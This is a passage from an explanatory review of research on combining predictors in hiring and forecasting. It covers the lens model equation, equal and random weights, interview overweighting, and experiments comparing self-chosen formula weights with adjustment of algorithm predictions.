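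A person who makes holistic predictions also gives each predictor some weight, whether or not she realizes it. Researchers can estimate her implicit weights by running a regression of her predictions on the predictors. They can then split her accuracy into parts with the lens model equation, which the psychometrician Ledyard Tucker published in 1964:

accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

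- Accuracy is the correlation between her predictions and the outcomes.
- G measures her knowledge of the right weights. It is the correlation between the predictions of a formula with her implicit weights and those of a formula with the optimal weights.
- Rₑ measures how predictable the outcome is. It is the predictive validity of the optimal weights.
- Rₛ measures her consistency. It is the correlation between her actual predictions and those of the formula with her implicit weights.
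- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if her departures from her usual weights contain some insight, for example because she has private information.

In the example above, the optimal weights give Rₑ = .374. A manager who implicitly weights the predictors equally has G = .346 ÷ .374 = .93. If her consistency is .70 and her departures from her own weights add no accuracy, her overall accuracy is .93 × .374 × .70, or about .24, the same as that of a formula that puts 60% of the weight on the weakest predictor.

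A consistency of .70 means that her implicit weights explain about half of the variation in her predictions. The rest may be random, or it may come from a more complicated rule that she follows reliably, such as ignoring the interview whenever the test score is low. Following such a rule also lowers measured consistency. If the rule is a good one, C will be above zero.

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected lens model results from 78 papers, covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 individual judgments. Four fifths of the tasks were done in laboratories. (The published version, from 2008, covers 249 tasks from 86 papers.) On average, people's accuracy was .55, the predictability of the outcome was .79, knowledge of the weights was .81, consistency was .80 and C was only .05.

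On average, inconsistency reduced people's accuracy roughly as much as wrong weights did. Applying their own weights with perfect consistency would have raised their accuracy from .55 to .64, according to Karelaia and Hogarth. Using the optimal weights with their usual consistency would have raised it to about .79 × .80 = .63. In the typical task, inconsistency probably reduced accuracy more than wrong weights did, because the median for knowledge of the weights was .91, and a minority of tasks with very poor weights pulled the average down.

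People matched the optimal weights less well when they had more predictors to combine. Knowledge, which measures this match, averaged .88 with two or three predictors and .71 with more. People were most accurate (.66) in tasks where the optimal weights were equal, and least accurate (.51) where each predictor's optimal weight was larger than all the smaller ones combined. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that people approach a task with simple expectations about how it works. If people start from roughly equal weights, they'll do well in most situations and badly when one predictor is far better than the others.

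After Karelaia and Hogarth allowed for differences between tasks, experts matched the optimal weights no better than novices, though they were more consistent. Seeing outcomes didn't improve people's performance, but information about how the predictors relate to the outcome did. A decision aid that asks users for weights would therefore probably help them more by showing each predictor's validity than by showing a record of past successes and failures.

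### The pull of the interview

In hiring, people's errors in weighting tend to go in the same direction. *The Gargantuan Gap* (Eichenauer, 2024) reviews research on what hiring managers believe about selection methods. Many prefer unstructured interviews, in which the interviewer asks whatever comes to mind, to structured ones, although structured interviews predict performance better. In one survey, human resources professionals ranked 12 methods by how well they predict performance. They put years of work experience first and ability tests third, whereas the researchers' ranking, based on meta-analyses, put ability tests first and experience seventh. Between surveys about 20 years apart, beliefs about structured interviews moved closer to the evidence, but beliefs about ability tests moved further from it.

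Some of the evidence on the weights managers use is more favorable than the evidence on their beliefs. Eichenauer also describes laboratory studies in which managers rated hypothetical applicants from scores for ability and several personality traits. In some, the managers gave the most weight to ability and conscientiousness, as the research would recommend. They may have done so because they had no interview to distract them. Managers prefer to learn about a trait from an interview rather than a written test, so the format of the information appears to matter as well as its content.

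Kausel, Culbertson and Madrid (2016), in *Overconfidence in personnel selection*, tested how seeing interview scores affects hiring judgments. According to Scientific American's *Interviews May Lead Us Astray When Hiring Someone*, hiring managers saw pairs of profiles based on real airline employees and tried to pick the better performer. All of them saw scores for intelligence and conscientiousness, and some also saw a score from an unstructured interview. Those who saw the interview score chose worse and were more overconfident. In a further experiment, undergraduates who saw the interview scores lost more of the points they bet on their own predictions.

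The airline data show how easily this can happen. Luan, Reb and Gigerenzer (2019), in *Ecological Rationality*, report the correlations for 236 people whom the airline hired and whose supervisors rated them about three months later. Validity was .30 for the ability test, .22 for conscientiousness and .06 for the interview, and the predictors barely correlated with one another (.10, .11 and .02). Putting these figures into the formula for a weighted sum gives the following:

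| Weights (ability, conscientiousness, interview) | Predictive validity |
|---|---|
| Optimal (56 : 39 : 5) | .357 |
| The two tests equally, no interview | .351 |
| Ability test alone | .300 |
| All three equally | .312 |
| Mostly interview (20 : 20 : 60) | .202 |

Adding the interview to the two tests improves the prediction only if the interview gets less than about a quarter of the weight of each test, and even then the gain is negligible. Almost any manager who takes the interview seriously will therefore do worse than one who never sees it. Giving the interview too much weight would explain the managers' poorer choices in the experiment, but the extra predictor may also have made them less consistent, and the drop in accuracy alone isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

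The interview may be better than these figures suggest. The airline had hired everyone in the data. If it had turned away people who interviewed badly, the correlation among those it hired would understate the interview's value. With 236 people, chance could also have reduced a true validity of almost .20 to .06. A structured interview would probably have done better.

Jason Dana and colleagues found a similar result with students in 2013. People predicted students' grades less accurately when they interviewed the students than when they saw only the students' previous grades. *Belief in the unstructured interview* explains that the noisy impressions from an interview dilute people's use of valid information, and that interviewers can form a coherent impression from almost anything an interviewee says. Interviewers may also overrate their own contribution. RandM Lab's *New publication on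 interviewer overconfidence* (2022) summarizes three laboratory studies in which people judged interview questions to be more valid when they had written them themselves. Putting more effort into the questions raised people's opinion of them but didn't make them better.

People can also give first impressions too much weight long after better information arrives. National Affairs reprinted the abstract of a study of promotions in which employers' initial assessments of workers did not help predict performance after the first year. Managers still relied on them for promotions for at least six years, even when the researchers controlled for performance. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias. The best weight for the old assessment would have been close to zero, so a formula with equal weights would also have given it too much weight.

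### Equal and random weights

If small errors in the weights reduce accuracy only slightly, crude formulas should predict well. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes distinguished "proper" linear models, whose weights are optimal for predicting the outcome, from "improper" ones, whose weights are chosen another way, such as by intuition or by setting them all equal. Dawes presented evidence that even improper models predict numerical outcomes better than clinical intuition does, and that equal weights are quite robust.

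*The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) describes an earlier model that predicts whether a couple is happy by subtracting how often they argue from how often they have sex. In data on 42 couples, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, and 28 of the 30 happy couples had sex more often than they argued. The model weights the two frequencies equally, so nobody had to estimate weights. But the sample was small, and the couples were asked about their happiness after they had counted their arguments, which could have influenced their answers.

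Dawes and Bernard Corrigan had gone further in 1974 by drawing the weights at random. They kept every weight positive and applied the same random weights to every case. In five prediction tasks, these formulas did at least as well as human judges, on average. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, repeated the idea with 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists with doctorates had rated each candidate on seven dimensions, such as leadership, communication and judgment, and then overall. The outcome to be predicted was the supervisor's later rating of the candidate's performance.

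Yu and Kuncel compared the experts' overall ratings with several ways of combining the seven scores. For one of them, they drew seven random weights between 0 and 0.5 and used them for all candidates. For another, they drew new random weights for each candidate, which made the weighting completely inconsistent. They repeated both procedures 10,000 times in each dataset. The predictive validities (averages, for the random weights) were:

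| Method | Company A | Company B, 1980s | Company B, 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weights | .25 | .40 | .30 |
| Equal weights | .19 | .33 | .22 |
| Same random weights for everyone | .18 | .34 | .24 |
| Experts' overall ratings | .17 | .16 | .13 |
| New random weights for each candidate | .09 | .16 | .12 |

At Company B, all 20,000 sets of consistent random weights beat the experts. At Company A, 77% did, though the average difference was tiny. The experts usually did better than completely inconsistent weights, so they had some idea of what mattered. At Company B, however, that advantage was small. The experts may also have known more about the candidates than the seven scores, which would make their results look even worse.

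Yu and Kuncel tested the optimal weights on the same candidates they had calculated them from, so those three figures are too high. A standard correction (adjusted R²) lowers them to about .18, .36 and .27. At Company A, this eliminates their advantage over equal weights. A company with records for only a few hundred employees may gain little by estimating weights instead of using equal ones.

These results are encouraging for tools with self-chosen weights, since even a little knowledge of the job should help a manager choose better weights than random ones. But random errors are partly harmless because they scatter around equal weights, whereas people's errors may all favor the same weak predictor. The average also doesn't show how poorly some random weights performed. At Company A, random weights gave validities from .10 to .22, and nobody could have known beforehand which weights would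 do poorly.

Each dataset included between 23 and 30 assessors, and Yu and Kuncel had too few candidates per assessor to measure how accurate each one was. Some of the apparent inconsistency may therefore come from differences between assessors rather than from individuals who changed their minds. The same problem will arise if several managers each set their own weights and each assess some of the applicants. Every manager will be perfectly consistent, but an applicant's score will still depend on who assessed him. A company can avoid this by having the managers agree on one set of weights or by averaging the weights they choose.

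### Why a model of the judge often beats the judge

The lens model equation also explains the old finding that a formula imitating a person tends to predict better than the person does. The formula uses the person's implicit weights, which Neumann and colleagues list among the possible sources of weights, and it can be built without knowing the outcomes. Since its weights are no better than the person's, any advantage must come from what it leaves out of the person's judgments.

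The formula leaves out every departure from her usual weights. Because it is perfectly consistent, the first part of the equation rises from G × Rₑ × Rₛ to G × Rₑ. The second part disappears, along with any private information that her departures contained. The formula is therefore more accurate than she is unless that information improved her accuracy more than her inconsistency reduced it.

For example, the judgments of the manager with equal implicit weights and a consistency of .70 have a validity of .242. A formula with her weights has a validity of .346, so her inconsistency lowers her validity by .104. To make up for this, C, the correlation between her departures from her usual weights and the part of performance that the optimal formula cannot explain, would have to be at least .16.

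Some experts may reach that level. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, C averaged .17 in tasks with experts and .03 in tasks with novices. With the other parts of the equation at the experts' average values, their departures added roughly .06 to their accuracy and their inconsistency took away about .09, so the model of the judge was still slightly more accurate. C was also higher in tasks where people gathered the information themselves (.13) than where researchers supplied it (.03), probably because people had noticed things that the researchers' formulas didn't include. This is a reason to give professionals a way to add private information, even if it is better not to let them set the weights.

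Across all the task categories Karelaia and Hogarth examined, the model of the judge was more accurate on average than the judge. Its advantage was larger when the outcome was more predictable and the judge less consistent or less experienced. Karelaia and Hogarth caution that a proper test of such models requires new cases. In *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013) looked at 49 tasks in which people got no feedback, as is common at work, and found that correcting for measurement error and similar problems increased the models' advantage.

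A model of the judge uses the weights she applies in practice, which may differ from the weights she would type into a tool. Yu and Kuncel point out that even experts can lack insight into how they weight information. A manager may believe she cares most about ability and still rely more on the interview. Typing in her weights will make her consistent, and it will also correct her habits if her stated beliefs are better than they are. If her beliefs are worse, she will lose some of the benefit of consistency. Yu and Kuncel expect that letting people enter their own weights into a formula would probably improve prediction, and later experiments with working tools tested this.

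### When the weights matter more

Wrong weights are tolerable only if every predictor counts in the right direction. In the example with validities of .30, .20 and .10, reversing the sign of the interview's weight lowers the validity of equal weights from .346 to .231. Reversing the ability test's weight instead lowers it to zero, because the test's validity of .30 cancels the other two, which add up to .30. Dawes's model of marriage would likewise be useless if it added arguments instead of subtracting them. A designer can prevent such errors by fixing the direction of each predictor and letting users choose only the size of its weight.

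Equal weights also do badly when one predictor is much better than the rest. With three uncorrelated predictors whose validities are .50, .05 and .05, the optimal weights give a validity of .505, the best predictor alone gives .50, and equal weights give only .346. Luan and colleagues studied a rule suited to such cases. It compares two applicants on the most valid predictor and chooses the better one if the difference is large enough. Otherwise it moves on to the next predictor.

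In the airline data, the ability test had higher validity than the other two predictors combined. There, this rule picked the better of two employees more often than logistic regression did, and it used fewer than 1.5 of the three predictors on average. Three machine-learning methods (LASSO regression, random forests and support vector machines) did no better than the rule. Even the best result was below 63% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. In simulations of many other hiring situations, regression did better than the rule in 44% of comparisons with samples of 30 cases and 65% with samples of 1,000. The simple rule is therefore mainly useful when a company has little data, because regression weights from a small sample are unreliable.

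A weighted sum can also fail because the predictors interact. Suppose a preference for working alone improves performance in half of a company's jobs and harms it equally in the other half. Across all the jobs, the preference has zero correlation with performance, so no single weight can make use of it. A formula that treats the two kinds of job separately can use it, and so can an experienced manager. The low average C in Karelaia and Hogarth's data suggests that people rarely gain much from such patterns, but many of the tasks were laboratory tasks that researchers had designed to exclude them.

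The case for equal weights depends on someone having already chosen a few good predictors. If a designer adds 97 useless ones to the three in the first example, the optimal weights still give .374, but equal weights give 0.60 ÷ √100 = .06. Machine-learning models often have hundreds of inputs, many of which have no obvious direction or matter only in combination with others, so asking a manager to weight them one by one would be pointless. She could still weight a handful of summary scores, such as separate predictions of sales, teamwork and attendance, because she can understand what each measures and in which direction it should count.

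## Which costs less accuracy, choosing the weights or adjusting the result?

Choosing the weights seems to reduce accuracy slightly less than adjusting the results, and it is much better at preventing very poor predictions. In the most informative comparison, a hiring experiment, people who chose a formula's weights reached an average predictive validity of .31, compared with .28 for people who adjusted the predictions of a good formula. Both groups did far better than people who predicted holistically (.16) but worse than the good formula on its own (.36). Adjusting the results could still be more accurate where the interface keeps the changes small or where users have private information.

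### Predicting students' grades

Neumann, Niessen and colleagues (2021), in *The Autonomy-Validity Dilemma in Mechanical Judgment Procedures*, asked students to predict the first-year grades of university applicants from high school grades, an admission test and a personal statement. In the first of two studies, 150 students predicted the grades of five applicants and tried five procedures:

- In holistic prediction, they looked at the scores and combined them in their heads.
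- With separate weights, they divided 100% among the predictors anew for each applicant.
- With general weights, they divided the 100% once, and a formula applied the result to every applicant.
- With adjustment, they saw a statistical model's predictions and could change them as much as they liked.
- With the fixed model, they imagined that the model made the predictions and that they could not change them.

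Choosing separate weights for each applicant isn't mechanical prediction, because a student could give the admission test 60% of the weight for one applicant and 20% for the next. This kind of inconsistency makes holistic prediction inaccurate. The procedure produced unpromising results, and the researchers dropped it from the second study. In that study, 192 students each judged ten applicants and could change the model's predictions only within limits.

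Students felt about equally autonomous under every procedure except the fixed model, which they rated much lower. Choosing one set of weights therefore felt roughly as free as deciding about each applicant, even though students gave up all control over individual cases. Autonomy ratings were higher for general weights than for the fixed model by 1.17 standard deviations in the first study and 1.35 in the second. Students were also more willing to use general weights, by 0.54 and 0.81 standard deviations.

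The differences in accuracy were smaller. The fixed model always predicted better than the students did, and the other procedures had similar predictive validity. According to *The Autonomy-validity Dilemma in Mechanical Prediction Procedures*, the 2022 article on the same studies, general weights and adjustment tended to be slightly more valid than holistic prediction. Neumann and colleagues considered both procedures promising but cautioned that their results did not allow a clear conclusion about a compromise between autonomy and validity. The students made only five or ten predictions with each procedure, which makes it hard to separate skill from luck.

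The researchers also tested whether it helps to know how valid each predictor is. Every student had this information in the first study, and a random half had it in the second. The information slightly improved accuracy when students chose general weights, but not when they predicted holistically or adjusted the model's predictions.

The lens model equation may explain why. Information about the predictors improves a person's knowledge of the right weights, but she benefits less if she applies them inconsistently. Suppose the optimal weights have a validity of .40 and the information raises her knowledge from .80 to .90. If a formula applies her weights, her accuracy rises by .10 × .40 = .04. If she predicts holistically with a consistency of .70, it rises by only .028. The information can help even less when she adjusts the predictions of a model that already has the optimal weights, because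 those predictions already reflect it, so at best it gives her a reason not to change them.

### Predicting job performance

A later experiment gives clearer evidence, because each participant made or received predictions for 40 applicants. Neumann, Niessen and colleagues (2022) used Mechanical Turk to recruit 269 people with hiring experience for *The Effects of Autonomy in Mechanical Prediction on Perceived Stakeholder Perceptions*. (The journal version is titled *"Adding an egg" in algorithmic decision making*.) Budzynski's (2022) master's thesis on the same experiment, *Autonomy-Enhanced-Judgement is a Promising Decision-Tool to Improve Hiring Decisions*, describes the procedure in detail and shows how much the participants differed from one another.

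The researchers picked 40 applicants from the airline data so that their scores correlated with one another and with job performance almost exactly as in the full dataset. Each applicant had an ability test score, a conscientiousness score and a rating from an unstructured interview. Participants saw these scores or had a formula combine them, and could earn up to $5 for accurate predictions of the applicants' later job performance.

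The researchers assigned each participant to one procedure at random. Some predicted holistically. Others saw the predictions of a formula that gave 53% of the weight to ability, 28% to conscientiousness and 19% to the interview, and could change them without limit. (These weights came from a meta-analysis of earlier research.) A third group chose their own percentages, which a formula then applied to all 40 applicants. The last group had to accept the 53/28/19 formula as it was. The predictive validities were:

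| Procedure | People | Average | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic prediction | 54 | .16 | .19 | −.27 | .42 |
| Adjusting the formula's predictions | 93 | .28 | .12 | −.20 | .44 |
| Choosing the weights | 79 | .31 | .04 | .19 | .37 |
| Fixed formula | 43 | .36 | – | – | – |

Budzynski gives .35 instead of .36 for the fixed formula, which makes no practical difference. The difference between .28 and .31 is statistically significant, but only modestly (p = .034).

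Suppose a company hires the top tenth of a large group of applicants. Based on these figures, employees chosen by holistic prediction would perform 0.28 standard deviations better than the average applicant. That advantage would be 0.49 with adjusted predictions, 0.54 with self-chosen weights and 0.63 with the fixed formula. Replacing holistic prediction with either adjusted predictions or self-chosen weights would therefore improve performance about four or five times as much as switching from the first of these to the second.

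Participants who chose their own weights did about as well, on average, as they would have done by weighting the three predictors equally, which has a validity of .312 in the full airline data. Their advantage over the holistic group probably came mostly from consistency rather than special insight into the predictors. This fits the earlier finding that consistent weights lose little accuracy even when they are wrong.

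Consistency may not explain the whole gap. If people in the holistic group had used equally good weights in their heads, and their departures from those weights had added nothing to accuracy, their consistency would have been only about .16 ÷ .31 = .52, far below the average of .80 that Karelaia and Hogarth found across many tasks. Either these participants were unusually inconsistent or they gave the interview more weight than people do when they have to write down a percentage.

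Carelessness could also have contributed. Someone who loses interest after ten applicants will predict the other thirty carelessly if she makes each prediction herself, but choosing weights requires her to concentrate only once. The researchers excluded people who finished in under ten minutes or failed attention checks, but that can't have removed every bored participant. The advantage of self-chosen weights would still be real, since managers also get tired of reading applications, but it may be smaller among people who care about the outcome.

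### Why self-chosen weights rarely fail badly

The two kinds of control differed more in their worst results than in their averages. The least successful person who chose weights had a validity of .19, about the same as a formula that puts 60% of the weight on the interview. The least successful person who adjusted the result had a validity of −.20, which is worse than choosing at random, because the applicants she rated higher tended to perform slightly worse.

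If no weight is negative and every predictor has a positive validity, a weighted sum is at least as valid as its weakest predictor. Its validity is w′v ÷ √(w′Rw). The top of the fraction is at least the lowest validity multiplied by the sum of the weights. The bottom is at most the sum of the weights, which it would reach only if all the predictors correlated perfectly, so the result is at least the lowest validity. In the full airline data, even a manager who put 100% of the weight on the interview would have had a validity of .06, which is nearly useless but not negative.

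Adjustment has no such floor when users can make changes of any size, because they can reverse the order of the applicants. If the adjusters' results followed a normal distribution, about a quarter of them had validities below .20 and another quarter beat the fixed formula. So if a company let its managers adjust predictions freely, some would improve on the formula and others would lose most of its predictive value, and the company would not know beforehand which managers would improve on it.

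Luck probably explains part of this spread. Someone who guesses at random for 40 applicants will have an average validity of zero, with a standard deviation of .16. So a result of −.20 doesn't prove that someone's judgment is worse than guessing, nor does .44 prove that it is excellent. An employer who sees a manager beat the formula over 40 applicants should be slow to conclude that the manager can do it again.

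### How large the changes can be

Whether adjustment costs more than self-chosen weights depends on how much people adjust. Suppose someone's changes are unrelated both to the formula's predictions and to the applicants' later performance. If k is the standard deviation of her changes divided by the standard deviation of the formula's predictions, then:

validity after adjustment = validity of the formula ÷ √(1 + k²)

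Random changes lower the formula's validity from .36 to .31, the average for self-chosen weights, when their standard deviation is .59 times that of the formula's predictions. They lower it to .28, the adjusters' average, when the ratio is .81. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 10 points, random changes with a standard deviation below about 6 points will therefore reduce accuracy less than the participants' own weights did.

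A limit can keep changes below that level. If the interface allowed changes of at most 5 points, even someone who moved every prediction by the full 5 points, up or down at random, would have a validity of .32. If her changes were spread evenly between −5 and 5, it would be about .35. This fits the third Dietvorst experiment, in which people who could make only limited changes were about as accurate as people with the fixed model. The .28 in the hiring experiment applies to free adjustment, so it probably understates the accuracy of limited adjustment. Changes that systematically favored the weaker applicants would reduce accuracy more than random ones, but a limit would restrict that loss too.

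Private information would also help the adjusters. If c is the correlation between a person's changes and the applicants' later performance, the formula becomes:

validity after adjustment = (validity of the formula + k × c) ÷ √(1 + k²)

With k at .81, a correlation of about .05 would match the average for self-chosen weights, and about .13 would match the fixed formula. In Karelaia and Hogarth's tasks with experts, the similar measure C averaged .17, so real experts might meet this standard, at least where they know things that the formula doesn't include. Participants in the hiring experiment had no such knowledge, because they saw the same three scores that the formula used. The experiment therefore measured how much accuracy adjustment loses, but gave participants little chance to add any.

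### The instructions

The instructions probably made adjustment look more accurate than it would be in ordinary use. Adjusters read a warning that changing a formula's predictions on the basis of intuition and expertise usually makes them less accurate. They also read that an assessment professional had based the formula on numerous research findings, and they saw its weights. Few employers give managers such a clear reason to leave a prediction alone, and managers who had read no warning might have made larger changes.

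The people who chose weights had less help than the adjusters, who knew what a good formula looked like. Those choosing weights read that formulas predict better than intuition, but their instructions did not identify the most valid predictor. The student studies suggest that this information would have improved their weights slightly. Even without it, they did slightly better than the adjusters.

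This result concerns only predictive validity, so it doesn't show which kind of control leads to smaller errors. The researchers had stretched the 53/28/19 formula's predictions so that the weakest of the 40 applicants scored 1 and the strongest 5. That spread is much too wide for a formula with a validity of .36. An adjuster who pulled every prediction toward the middle could have reduced the mean absolute error considerably without changing the correlation. The comparison might turn out differently for a planner who has to order the right number of crates.

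### Which one would people rather use?

Choosing the weights and adjusting the result both restored nearly all the perceived autonomy that people lost under the fixed formula. On a scale from 1 to 5, Budzynski reports average autonomy ratings of 4.23 for holistic prediction, 4.15 for adjustment, 4.05 for choosing the weights and 3.25 for the fixed formula. The first three did not differ significantly.

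People also care what their bosses and colleagues will think. Participants with either kind of control expected others to see them as more competent (by 0.77 standard deviations) and more in control of the decision (by 0.96) than participants with the fixed formula did. Adjusting predictions and choosing weights did not differ noticeably on either measure. Control did not clearly reduce participants' fear that an algorithm might replace them.

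The effect on willingness to use the procedure was much weaker. Average willingness was 3.19 for the fixed formula, 3.38 for choosing the weights, 3.42 for adjusting the result, and 3.48 for holistic prediction. Budzynski found no significant difference among the four groups. Neumann and colleagues estimated that the two kinds of control together raised willingness by 0.28 standard deviations compared with the fixed formula, but the plausible range was 0.00 to 0.56.

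The student studies probably found larger effects partly because each student tried several procedures. Someone who has just chosen her own weights will notice when the next procedure doesn't let her, whereas participants in the hiring experiment knew only the procedure they had. The instructions may also have mattered. Budzynski suggests that reading about the superiority of formulas may have made participants more willing to use one, or led them to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The fixed-formula group was also small, with only 43 people.

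Neither set of studies measured actual use. The experiments in which people had to commit to a method before earning a bonus offer stronger evidence on uptake, but they tested adjusting the result, not choosing the weights. The same is true of the 2025 bike-rental replication by Bohlen and colleagues, which let people adjust the model's predictions but not its weights. The evidence that people will use an algorithm is therefore stronger for adjusting the result, while the evidence on accuracy slightly favors choosing the weights.

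*Naar een professionelere selectiepsychologie* (Neumann, Niessen and Meijer, 2025), a Dutch overview of this research, concludes that preserving autonomy encourages people to use algorithms and often leads to more accurate decisions than holistic prediction. It also reports that training in mechanical prediction increased use. This is somewhat encouraging for an employer whose managers now decide holistically. But if an employer could simply require a good formula, the hiring experiment suggests that either kind of control would make decisions worse.

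### When the user can ignore her own formula

Self-chosen weights prevent inconsistency only if the formula makes the final prediction. *Examining the Effects of Experience and Customization on Decision Aid Use* (Stremic, Thiele and Jackson, 2018) tested a tool that left the final decision to the user. In the study, 372 people with at least a year of hiring experience chose between applicants in 20 pairs and predicted the applicants' performance. They saw scores for cognitive ability, conscientiousness and an interview. Random assignment determined who could customize the decision aid's weights and who practiced with the aid beforehand.

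People who could customize the aid made choices and predictions that differed more from the aid's, although the researchers had expected them to rely on it more. Practice with the aid reduced these differences, and people who had practiced with it and could not customize it stayed closest to it. An employer who wants managers to follow a validated formula may therefore do better to let them practice with it than to let them customize it.

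Stremic and colleagues conclude that customization leads to poorer decisions, but they measured agreement with the aid, not accuracy. If the aid's weights were good, people who departed from it probably chose worse on average. But people who disagree with an aid can be right, and the experiment did not compare their choices with the applicants' later performance. The result also doesn't contradict the .31 for self-chosen weights in the other hiring experiment, where participants could not depart from the formula once they had designed it. A tool that lets managers set the weights and then overrule the result may give them two chances to introduce errors.

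### Adjusting a mediocre formula

The adjusters in the hiring experiment started from a formula with good weights. Many organizations have something cruder, such as a total score that counts every predictor equally. Shu (2018), in *Debias Human Judgment with a Common Decision Bias*, tested whether anchoring on such a score could still improve people's predictions. The 1,234 participants in the final sample, also recruited on Mechanical Turk, used five personality scores to predict how likely each of 40 employees was to behave in ways that harmed the organization. Everyone learned which traits were most predictive, with conscientiousness at the top.

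A control group of 189 people saw only the personality scores. The others also saw a prediction that weighted all five traits equally. They judged whether it was too high, too low or about right, then made their own prediction from 0 to 100.

People who saw the equal-weight prediction made predictions with an average validity of .41, compared with .38 in the control group, a small but statistically significant gain. They were also more consistent (.94 against .89), and their predictions were closer to the formula's, differing by an average of 10 points instead of 17. In several earlier studies that Shu reviews, seeing a statistical prediction also improved people's judgments a little, but usually didn't make them as accurate as the formula. Most of these studies had fewer than ten judges.

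In Shu's experiment, however, 64% of the people who saw the equal-weight formula's prediction were more accurate than the formula. Random changes usually make a valid prediction worse, so this is unlikely to be luck alone. Participants knew that conscientiousness mattered more than extraversion or openness, but the formula gave the traits equal weight. Adjustment can therefore be worthwhile when users know about a flaw in the formula.

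Shu also found that larger changes went with greater accuracy among people who beat the formula and with lower accuracy among those who did not. Random changes would produce much the same pattern, so it does not show that some people know when to make large changes. Someone who copies the formula exactly will match its accuracy, and only people who depart from it can end up far above or below.

Users with more hiring experience stayed slightly further from the formula and were slightly less accurate. These correlations were weak (.12 with distance and −.08 with accuracy), but they give no reason to expect experienced recruiters to adjust better than other people. Whether people believed that the prediction came from an expert, a statistical formula or a model of an expert's judgments made no measurable difference to how closely they followed it. An employer probably can't make managers follow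 a formula more closely just by presenting its output as an expert's opinion.

The formula in Shu's study gave too little weight to conscientiousness for every employee. Participants tried to correct this with 40 separate changes, and each time the equal-weight prediction biased their answer toward it. People who saw those predictions gave conscientiousness 30% of the weight on average, compared with 46% in the control group. A user who knows that a predictor deserves more weight can correct the formula once, and the change will apply equally to every case.

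## Does greater use make up for the accuracy lost?

Where people are free to ignore an algorithm, greater use usually makes up for the accuracy lost to adjustments, especially if the interface limits their size. Based on figures from the 2018 forecasting experiments, the average error falls from about 22.5 percentiles with a fixed model to about 19.5 with one that people can adjust by up to 10 points. Unlimited adjustment needs about 1.5 times as many users as the fixed model to match its average error, and it may not attract that many. Where an organization can require people to use the algorithm, allowing adjustments can't increase use, so only the adjustments themselves affect accuracy.

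### The break-even condition

When some people use a tool and the rest predict on their own, the average error is:

average error = uptake × users' error + (1 − uptake) × error of people alone

The tool's gain is the difference between the error of people alone and the error of its users. Putting this into the formula gives:

average error = error of people alone − uptake × gain

An adjustable tool therefore beats a fixed one if its uptake multiplied by its gain is larger, which is the same as:

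adjustable uptake ÷ fixed uptake > fixed gain ÷ adjustable gain

In the invented hiring company, managers had an error of 26 points when working alone, 20 when using the fixed formula and 22 when using the adjustable one. The fixed formula reduced each user's error by 6 points and the adjustable one by 4, so the adjustable formula needed 1.5 times as many users to match the fixed one's overall gain. It had 1.75 times as many (70% of managers against 40%), so it came out slightly ahead. For every 100 managers, 30 new users each improved by 4 points, while the 40 who would have accepted the fixed formula each did worse by 2.

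Greater use can make up for only so much lost accuracy, because uptake can't exceed 100%. In this company, if more than 67% of managers would accept the formula as it is, letting them change it will raise the average error even if everybody then uses it.

### The 2018 numbers

The third experiment in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* provides errors for each way of working, and the first provides uptake. People who relied on themselves had an average error of 24.50 percentiles. The other figures follow from that:

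| Version of the model | Users' error | Gain over people alone | Uptake needed, relative to the fixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 18.20 | 6.30 | 1.00 |
| Changes of up to 10 percentiles | 17.90 | 6.60 | 0.95 |
| Free changes | 20.25 | 4.25 | 1.48 |

At 32% uptake, the fixed model lowers the average error from 24.50 to about 22.5 (24.50 − 0.32 × 6.30). At 76% uptake, the bounded version lowers it to about 19.5. The small difference in error between the two when used (17.90 for the bounded version, 18.20 for the fixed model) hardly matters, because if they were equally accurate at 18.20, the bounded version's average would be 19.7.

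Free adjustment keeps only about two thirds of the model's gain in accuracy. If it also attracted 76% of people, the average error would be 21.3, still lower than with the fixed model. Equal uptake is a reasonable assumption, because in the third experiment 53% of people who had used bounded adjustment chose it again, and 51% of those who had used free adjustment chose that again. But free adjustment's advantage over the fixed model depends on how many people reject the fixed model. In the second experiment, 47% accepted the fixed model and 71% accepted bounded adjustment with a 10-percentile limit. If 71% also accepted free adjustment, it and the fixed model would both give an average error of about 21.5, while bounded adjustment would give 19.8.

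These calculations are only illustrative, because the uptake and error figures come from different people, and the people in the third experiment chose their own methods. The 24.50 figure is especially uncertain because it comes from the minority who still preferred their own judgment after a round of feedback. If people in general had an error of 22 when working alone, free adjustment would need 2.2 times the uptake of the fixed model instead of 1.5 times. Adjustment is therefore harder to justify where people already predict fairly well on their own.

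However, the basic result doesn't depend on the formula. In the first two experiments, the groups randomly assigned to bounded adjustment made smaller errors on average. Those averages include everyone who refused the model, so they reflect both the greater use and the accuracy lost to adjustment.

### Uptake and accuracy in the same people

The bike-rental replication by Bohlen and colleagues allows a similar calculation within one experiment. Of the participants offered the fixed model, 51.1% used it, and the average error across the whole group was 128.3 bikes. If the model's error was 80 bikes, as participants had read, those who refused it must have been off by about 179 bikes on average, because 0.511 × 80 + 0.489 × 179 is about 128.

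In the group that could move predictions by up to 50 bikes, 73.9% of people used the model, and the group's average error was 109.5 bikes. If those who refused the model were again off by 179 bikes, those who used it were off by about 85. This is a rough estimate, which would fall to 78 if those who refused were off by 20 bikes more than assumed and rise to 92 if they were off by 20 fewer.

| Version of the model | Average error when people could refuse | Estimated error if everyone had to use it |
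|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 128 | 80 |
| Changes of up to 50 bikes | 110 | about 85 |
| Free changes | – | 100 |

Participants with free adjustment could not refuse to see the predictions, so that group's error needs no such estimate. The group that received the fixed model had the largest errors, even though that model was probably the most accurate tool in the experiment.

### When use is required

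If everyone has to use the tool, uptake is 100% for both versions, so the adjustable version is better only if its users' predictions are more accurate than the fixed model's. That did not happen in the randomized comparisons described so far, where free adjustment made predictions less accurate and bounded adjustment left accuracy about the same.

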